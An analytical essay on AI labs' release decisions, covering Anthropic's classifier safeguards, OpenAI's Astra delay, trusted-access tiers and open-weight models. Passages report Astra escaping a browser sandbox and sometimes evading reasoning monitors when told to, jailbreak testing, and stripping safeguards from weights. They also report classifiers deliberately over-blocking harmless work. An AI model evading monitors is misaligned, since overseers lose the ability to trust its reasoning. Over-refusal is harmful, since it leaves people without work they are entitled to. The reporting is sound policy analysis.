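General release depends on whether the lab can reliably separate these tasks. Anthropic does this mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train another model on Fable's answers (distillation). In Anthropic's tests, the cybersecurity classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although the tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers.

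A classifier cannot sort every request correctly, because harmless and harmful work may look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating substances in snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could come from a drug company or someone planning to poison people.

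Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. The margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a dangerous request. It also helps against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

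Because attackers are rare, almost all the requests blocked by a filter with a wide margin are harmless. As a made-up example, suppose that a model receives a million requests and 100 of them come from attackers. A narrow filter blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 1,000 harmless ones. A wider filter blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 30,000 harmless ones. The wider filter stops nine more attacks but blocks 29,000 more harmless requests, or about 3,200 for each additional attack stopped.

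The same arithmetic explains why vetting is useful. If only one request in a million from vetted users comes from an attacker, the lab could switch off the filter for them entirely and let through one attack per million requests, the same number that gets past the wide filter for the general public. A lab that knows who is asking can allow far more than one that can judge only the wording. But vetting helps only if strangers can't take over a vetted account, and a stolen account without filters would be very valuable to an attacker, so Anthropic requires security teams in its programme to use extra login checks and replace their access keys at least every seven days.

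The wide margin affected biologists most. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The better filter it introduced in August mostly helped with everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so professional biologists still could not do their work with Fable 5.

The safeguards have also affected ordinary programming. When Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a US export-control order had taken it off the market, it had a new classifier that more often flagged harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards still reduced performance in September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and the public Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The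 two are the same model, but when Fable 5.1's safeguards were triggered, an older and weaker model finished the task. Fable 5.1 still outscored the other public models in the comparison, the best of which scored 52.3%.

Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 can also look for vulnerabilities, but it cannot write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most applications blocked security questions still go to the much older Opus 4.8, as they did in June, even though Anthropic now also sells Opus 5.5. As Fable improves, the difference between its answers and the answers to blocked questions therefore grows, although fewer questions are blocked.

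### Why Fable 5 came out in June

Anthropic's explanation is that its safeguards had become good enough. The company had named this condition on April 7, before GPT-5.5 was on sale, so it did not invent the condition afterwards to justify following a rival. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short first round of testing.

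But better safeguards do not fully explain the release date. Anthropic admitted that the filters were still broader than it wanted, and that it had accepted this to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. It could have waited until August and launched with a much better biology filter, so it evidently thought that a few weeks mattered.

One possible reason is that a rival model was on the market. Once GPT-5.5 was available, holding back a Mythos-class model no longer kept those abilities from the public, but it still cost Anthropic sales. Understanding AI had noted in April that Anthropic's safety policy allowed for this. Under the policy, a company in the lead should delay a model with significant capabilities until it has a strong argument that release is safe or has lost its lead. By June, Anthropic could arguably have relied on either condition. The extra safety staff also moved over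 after GPT-5.5 came out, which would make sense if OpenAI's release had made the work more urgent.

OpenAI's release did not by itself end Anthropic's restriction, which lasted almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5 went on sale. Anthropic never sold the less protected Mythos Preview in response.

Anthropic also expected very high demand for Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Customers had wanted such a model in April too, but Anthropic could now offer one at a lower price. Once their free use ran out, Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, two and a half times the price of Fable 5. If the lower price reflected lower running costs, Anthropic could serve many more customers with the same chips.

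Safeguards, competition and price all changed between April and June, and one decision by one company can't show which was decisive. A clearer test would be a lab with good safeguards and no close rival, or one with poor safeguards and a close rival. Most plausibly, the safeguards determined what Anthropic was willing to sell, and competition and demand made it unwilling to wait for better safeguards.

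### Astra and the autumn releases

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August, this time with Fable 5 already on sale. It suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level. In one test, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

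OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay is evidence that a rival's product does not always force an immediate release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

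But the delay was short, and despite the highest danger rating, OpenAI kept only Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions restricted. On September 3 it released Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for security work, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

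OpenAI's safeguards also vary among ordinary users. Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk. A separate monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and stops work that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to approve the action before the model continues, but a task sent through the API ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

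This monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. It broke safety rules less often than Sol under normal conditions. But if models learn to hide what the monitors look for, a lab that relies on monitoring to justify general release has to find new methods.

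Dangerous abilities have spread to cheaper models. In a test of simulated cyberattacks that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had restricted models based on their abilities alone, it would have had to restrict Opus 5.5, which it recommends for most everyday work, only weeks after launching Mythos 5.1.

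### How much time defenders gained

The main argument for restriction is that defenders need a head start, because repairing software takes longer than attacking it. Glasswing found many flaws before the public had Fable 5. By June its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). But Understanding AI reported in April that 99% of the bugs found by Mythos Preview had no fix yet. CyberScoop also described repair as the bottleneck, and cited a joint report by three security organisations which warned that attackers with AI were likely to overwhelm many companies in the near term.

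Fixing vulnerabilities doesn't always require the most powerful model. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, helped customers fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At that rate, 10,000 fixes would take about 14 weeks, but Fable 5 launched nine weeks after Glasswing began. The comparison is rough because the flaws and software were different, but it suggests the head start was too short for defenders to finish the work. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of free Claude use for open-source developers who fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

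The two-version arrangement gives defenders more time than these dates suggest. Fable 5 was on general sale in June, but Anthropic did not let the public use it to look for vulnerabilities until September and still reserves exploit writing for vetted users. As long as the safeguards hold, defenders can keep their advantage for months while everyone else uses the same model for other work.

### Who gets the freer version

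So far, the labs themselves have mostly decided who counts as a defender. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, because a security company with the best model may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match. Glasswing's first partners were among the richest technology companies in the world, and some, including Google and Amazon, are investors in Anthropic. There was no published procedure for a small security company to join them.

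It made sense to begin with large companies because they maintain the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that nearly everyone depends on. One repair by Apple or Microsoft can protect hundreds of millions of people. This justifies giving them access first, but not leaving other organisations to lobby for a place.

Anthropic has since replaced much of this private selection with published criteria. On October 6 it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the levels in detail.

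| Level | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

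The new rules address part of the complaint about excluded researchers. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can now apply with a paid Claude subscription, an identity document and a description of the work. But the volunteer can't get Red Team Access, even though independent researchers may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. A small testing company without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. Security companies also need separate approval to use the models for clients, and they can't yet offer a product in which customers give the model instructions directly.

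Biologists waited longer than security experts. Anthropic promised them a trusted-access programme in June, but by September 1 it had enrolled only its first participants. Mythos 5.1 was also limited then to organisations in the United States, which excluded even trustworthy hospitals and laboratories abroad. The generally released version still lacked the part of the model that would have been most useful to these professionals.

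### The charge of marketing

Some critics doubted that safety was the real reason for restricting Mythos Preview. On the *Core Memory* podcast, Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its power, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

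But Mythos Preview's abilities were real. In independent tests by AISI, it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated network attack. A few months after Altman's remark, OpenAI delayed a model of its own over the same kind of danger. Not all of Anthropic's investors thought the warnings were good for business, either. Axios cited a report that some wanted Dario Amodei to tone them down.

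A shortage of computing power is a more convincing alternative motive. In April Anthropic's sales had roughly doubled in less than two months, and the company had already reduced usage limits at busy times. A leaked draft of its announcement described the new model as very expensive to run. The Decoder and Understanding AI both suggested that Anthropic might not have been able to offer Mythos Preview widely. If so, Anthropic gave up little revenue by restricting the model, because it could not have served most of the customers it turned away. In that case the episode is weak evidence that a lab would hold back a dangerous model it could sell widely.

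### Tiers set by regulators

In the autumn of 2026, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation proposed taking these decisions away from the labs. Under their *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, national AI safety institutes or an international standards body would sort AI systems into three tiers. The first tier, for learning, would contain deliberately limited systems that anyone could use anonymously. The second, for research and business, would require registration, with stricter checks for more capable systems. The third would contain systems at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations with a legitimate purpose could use. The operator would record their use and could withdraw access.

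A regulator would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, its area of use, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. A weak model could therefore be placed in the top tier if it controlled a power grid. The proposal includes an autonomy scale from 0 to 4. At level 3, a system works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create further AI agents or change how it is deployed.

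Public criteria and an independent judge would address the complaint that labs choose who benefits. The proposal also requires access for outside auditors and safety testers in the top two tiers, so they would not depend on a lab's goodwill. But it would leave ordinary people with much less access than they have now. Fable 5.2 can work for days and direct hundreds of other agents, which would probably put it at level 3 or 4 and push it towards the top tier. A good safety record could ease the conditions within a tier but could not move a system to a lower one. The translator who uses Fable 5.2 for harmless work today would then lose access to it.

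The proposal would make sense if filters couldn't reliably separate dangerous tasks from ordinary ones. The releases since June suggest that they can do so well enough for general sale, though with many mistaken refusals. The proposal's limits would also have to be updated as the technology improves, since an everyday model outscored Mythos 5.1 on hacking tests within months. Finally, Toh and Jain would ban publishing the weights of a top-tier model, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy for a few hundred dollars. The ban works only if every developer able to build these models obeys it, including those in other countries.

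## Open-weight models as a limit on withholding

A lab can refuse to sell its best model, but it can't stop people from using one that another company has already published. On July 27, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. The model scored about as well on a widely used index of model ability as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had launched in April, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. If every closed lab had stopped selling its models that day, the public would still have had a model of that standard. Open weights therefore set a minimum level of access. That minimum lasts because copies stay online even if the developer takes down its own download page, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

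Most people use models this large through a cloud company that runs a copy and charges by the token. Many companies can run the same file, so none can charge much more than it costs to run, which limits what a closed lab can charge for similar work. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $0.90 at those prices and $3.60 with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic can charge the extra $2.70 only if customers think Fable's answers are worth it. The real price gap may be smaller, because thezvi found in *On Kimi K3* that the earlier Kimi used many more tokens than its American rivals.

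The price of GPT-4-level performance has fallen in three years from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, attributes much of this fall to open models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, though, and better chips and software probably helped too.

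A lab that withholds a model keeps its capabilities exclusive only until an open-weight model matches them.

### How far the floor lies below the frontier

The best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. The lag had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, it measured the lag from the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The difference in score over that period averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched more than eight months apart.

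Four months is a generous estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one if the difference in their scores could be statistical noise. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones.

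The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6–7 months for cybersecurity in October. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The leading US models, with their safeguards off, took full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 did complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview in the spring. Less than four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with some of the same abilities, though it was much weaker at writing exploits.

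Open-weight models fall further behind closed models between open releases. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, matches each open model with the first closed model that scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November and 93 days behind on December 3, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By then, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

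All these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. If a lab uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models trail the released version by four months, open models are seven months behind what the lab has. If closed labs began to hold their models back for longer, open models would seem to be catching up even if the labs were as far ahead as before.

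Until 2026, open-weight models were also too weak for much paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. But they judge Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the latter from the Chinese lab Z.ai, capable of many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter, measured by tokens, were open, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. However, customers have paid heavily for the greater capability of closed models. Closed labs took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

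### Why companies give weights away

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights lets competitors sell the result. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in late 2025 that open-weight models often lack a clear business model. According to @IT's summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, their developers earn money in other ways: NVIDIA sells the chips that run the models, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google use their open models to attract cloud customers. Such companies gain when models are cheap, because customers have more left to spend on everything else. Cheap models also weaken rivals that depend mainly on selling access, especially OpenAI and Anthropic.

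A company that is behind can also release open weights to improve its reputation. Few foreign customers would pay a little-known Chinese start-up for a second-best model, but many will try a free one, and they can run it without sending their data to China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning Chinese labs trust and users around the world, at the cost of revenue. Outside developers also add to the model's value by adapting it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that they had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

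The Chinese government supports this strategy, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness". But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi demanded security and control in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

Some developers now try to keep part of the revenue they used to give up. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Meta set the same threshold for its newest open model. DeepSeek has no such limit, as Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social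 media* explains. These clauses hardly affect someone who runs the model privately, but they do affect the price cap, because a developer that can charge large cloud companies a fee can keep hosted prices above running cost.

### Two formal models of openness

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, ask how open a developer should make a model of a given quality. In their model, a generalist has built a base model of quality q₀. The generalist and a specialist, who adapts the model to one trade, first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then chooses an openness x between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and the specialist raises the quality to q₁. More openness makes the specialist's work cheaper. Without regulation, the generalist's payoff is

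x·e·q₁ + (1 − x)·s·q₁ − x·q₀ − (1 − x)·c·q₁

Here e is the gain in reputation from an open model, s is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed one, and c is the cost of running it. The term x·q₀ is the cost of documenting and releasing the model safely, which is assumed to rise with quality.

Suppose e is 0.3, s is 0.5 and c is 0.1. Full openness lets the specialist add 0.45 to the model's quality, however good the base model is. With a weak base model (q₀ = 0.05), the generalist earns 0.10 by opening it fully and 0.02 by keeping it closed. With a strong one (q₀ = 1), the generalist earns 0.40 by keeping it closed and loses 0.57 by opening it fully. The specialist's contribution is the same in both cases, but the generalist gives up more revenue by opening a better model. Qiu and colleagues' main result is that developers therefore tend to close their models as quality rises.

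The assumed release cost strongly affects when the generalist closes the model. In this example, it does so once q₀ passes about 0.12, but with no release cost the threshold would be 1.35. Qiu and colleagues also find that a penalty on closed models can persuade the developer of a weak model to open it, while the developer of a strong one may pay the penalty and keep the model closed.

Xu and colleagues model how openness could lose a developer customers. In the first period, an incumbent sets a fee and decides how open to be with its weights, documentation and tools. A customer then adapts the incumbent's model and gains experience using it. In the second period, an entrant offers an equally capable model. The information the incumbent published also makes the entrant's model easier to adopt, but the customer's experience is useful only with the incumbent's model. The customer stays if that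 experience saves it at least as much as the published information would save it with the entrant.

The result depends on k, the value of that experience. The values that Xu and colleagues use in one of their illustrations give these outcomes:

| Value of experience (k) | Incumbent's first fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Customer's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | The entrant's |
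| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | The incumbent's |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | The incumbent's |

When experience is worth little, the incumbent expects to lose the customer, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. When experience is worth more, the incumbent can keep the customer by publishing less. When it is worth more still, a low fee encourages so much use that the customer stays even though the incumbent publishes a lot. A law requiring full openness could backfire in this last case, because the incumbent would raise its fee instead of trying to keep the customer.

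Neither model includes a follower that overtakes the leader. Qiu and colleagues leave out rival developers, and Xu and colleagues assume that both companies' models are equally capable. Still, their results together suggest that a developer that moves into the lead will probably close its best model, unless its customers would leave regardless or are very firmly attached. Such a developer can sell its model without outside help and has customers worth defending.

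### Which developers opened and which closed

Meta fits this prediction best. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, when it usually trailed its competitors. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark at 155, within 3 points of the best closed models and 5 above the best open one. Meta released an open-weight version on October 15, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were selling much newer models, so Meta gave up less by publishing the weights.

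In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The model was well below OpenAI's best. It scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while the closed GPT-5, launched two days later, scored 150, so the open model could hardly take customers from the new flagship. OpenAI had announced the plan for an open model about two months after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* reported that Llama and the models of the French lab Mistral were also gaining users at the time. Llama had been available since 2023 without drawing a similar response from OpenAI, so DeepSeek's success is the more likely trigger, although the only evidence for this is the timing.

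Moonshot is the clearest exception. In the company's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Moonshot was also planning to sell shares to the public, but it still published the model's weights 12 days after it started selling access. Its terms have become more restrictive, though, since Epoch AI lists the earlier Kimi K2.6 as free of restrictions.

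Alibaba did roughly the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues' model predicts. In September 2025 it kept Qwen3-Max closed, although the model scored no higher on Epoch AI's index than an open Qwen model from July. In the summer of 2026, when Alibaba was claiming second place behind Fable, it published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model, with limits on commercial use. Competition among open developers may explain this. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and a company gains little by keeping a model closed when customers can download a similar one from a competitor. If so, public access to capable models is more secure with several strong open developers than with one.

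The other developers' behaviour is weaker evidence of what a leader would do, because they have stayed behind the frontier. DeepSeek has published its main models under permissive licences throughout. Mistral has also kept publishing weights, though it restricted commercial use of Mistral Large. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo in December 2026, a year after Garman's remark about the missing business model. Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, and Amazon can earn money by renting out the machines that run it.

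### Whether open models depend on closed ones

In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. This can be much cheaper than having a model discover good answers by trial and error. If open developers rely on distillation heavily, a closed lab that withholds its best model also keeps them from training on its answers, and open-weight models stop improving.

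Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of using American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K3 in this way. In response to this practice, Anthropic added code to its programming tool in March 2026 that detected users in China or with links to Chinese labs, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. thezvi also thinks distillation clearly contributed to Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes the model's weakness at cybersecurity and mathematics as a possible sign of it. Closed labs' filters block many cybersecurity questions, so a model trained on answers from those labs' models would have a gap there. The filters don't block mathematics questions, so they don't explain the weakness in mathematics.

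Distillation can't account for most of Kimi K3's capabilities. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9 and was off the market for part of that month, and Kimi K3 launched on July 16, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages of training. thezvi attributes many of the gains to Kimi K3's size of 2.8 trillion parameters, and notes that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on some of Moonshot's tests, which copying alone would not normally achieve.

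Fable 5 has had filters against distillation since its launch, yet by Raschka's measure the lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Either Moonshot got around the filters or it no longer needed Fable much.

Distillation probably speeds up open developers without being their main source of progress. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the best closed models gained about one point a month on Epoch AI's index. Suppose that open models keep the same pace and owe a third of it to distillation. If the closed labs stopped releasing models but kept improving them at that rate, open models would still improve, but an 8-point gap with the frontier would grow to 12 points in a year. The gap could grow less in practice because open developers can also learn from one another. Meta, for example, explicitly allows others to distil its open Muse Spark.

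### What could remove the floor

The cost of training could keep open developers from keeping pace. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with roughly 11 times as many, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Open developers have so far made up for much of that difference, but they might not if the leaders' spending keeps growing, or if investors and governments tire of paying for models that others can sell. If progress sped up, a constant lag would also mean a growing gap in capability, as would a constant release delay. RedMonk also found that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons.

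Government rules could act faster, because Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest open models. On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers weights and source code for models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max meet the size threshold. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*), but providers can switch those off.

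So far the rules have not stopped open releases. The commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source exports once the company had registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that registration became compulsory immediately and that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, completed it within a week. Moonshot published the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro under the interim rules. But the government could stop issuing the licences. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing was showing the world that it could cut off the supply.

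Existing copies would survive such a decision, and American and European developers would keep publishing open-weight models. Ergo gives a rough idea of how far the best open-weight models might then trail the closed frontier. It was 175 days behind at its release, almost four months further than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

American rules could also make open models a weaker limit on withholding. In late July the White House hinted at banning US companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, including Google and OpenAI, which sell closed ones. According to Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, Washington's unpredictable decisions about access to Fable and OpenAI's Sol have unintentionally driven customers towards open models.

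The best open models may become too large for anyone but big companies to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of NVIDIA's most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer reached the frontier's level within a year. Ordinary users can therefore use very capable open models while cloud companies host them, but would be limited to much weaker ones if those companies stopped. Meta's open Muse Spark falls in between, since it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

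### The misuse objection

Open weights reliably keep AI accessible, but they are hard to police for the same reasons. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. The government testers did not need to do this with Kimi K3, which helped them write exploits and attack networks without objecting. In another test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. AISI calls the danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

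Supporters of open-weight models reply that defenders need them too. When OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face first turned to closed models for help. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM instead. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated because criminals can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

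AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by 4–7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. A shorter lag gives the public better open models sooner, but it gives defenders with early access to closed models less time to prepare before similar capabilities are openly available. This trade-off is severe for cybersecurity, where software alone can do damage, and weaker for biological weapons, which also require materials and laboratory skill.

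Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's cybersecurity ability by removing cybersecurity data from its training. The published model solved 81% of the problems in a difficult security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. A determined group could try to reverse this modest reduction by retraining the model, but it would need suitable data and enough chips to train 2.8 trillion parameters.

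## Precedent, user protest and public opinion

Rival labs and open-weight models limit what a lab can withhold, because customers can go elsewhere. A lab's past releases can also limit what it withholds, even if it has promised nothing. Once a lab has sold several of its best models soon after finishing them, customers plan on getting the next one. A design studio, for example, may build its work around a model and budget for the upgrade.

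Observers also judge each lab by what its competitors have done. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* treated OpenAI's next model as the test of whether Anthropic's restraint in April 2026 would become an industry norm. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, an investor called beating OpenAI's Astra to market "quite a flex". A lab that departs from usual practice therefore has to give a public reason, which outsiders can dispute. But nobody can enforce a precedent, so its strength depends on what a lab would lose by breaking it.

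### From GPT-2 to paid access

In 2019 researchers expected more openness than they do now. They usually published trained models for anyone to download, as Howard (2019) pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI broke with this custom on February 14, 2019. Its new model, GPT-2, could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

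OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment, and said that it might be wrong and that OpenAI would discuss it again in six months. OpenAI had no customers waiting for GPT-2, but it still felt obliged to explain itself. Many language researchers were not persuaded. According to Howard, critics said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was holding it back to attract press coverage.

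In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, publishing increasingly large versions with time in between to study the effects. It released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and shared the two largest, including the full 1.5-billion version, with selected partners. One of its reasons for releasing the 345-million version was that many other groups could already train something as good.

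OpenAI released the full model in November, although it had not shown that the model was harmless. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. But the full model seemed to add little danger beyond that of the next largest version. In a Cornell survey, readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and noted that other developers had released larger models since August.

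GPT-2 can be cited as a precedent for withholding a model or for testing it before release. OpenAI's February decision to withhold the full model supports the first reading, and The Decoder credits that decision with establishing that labs don't have to release everything. The nine-month staged release as a whole supports the second reading. OpenAI continued it after larger models were available elsewhere because it wanted to give other developers an example of the full process.

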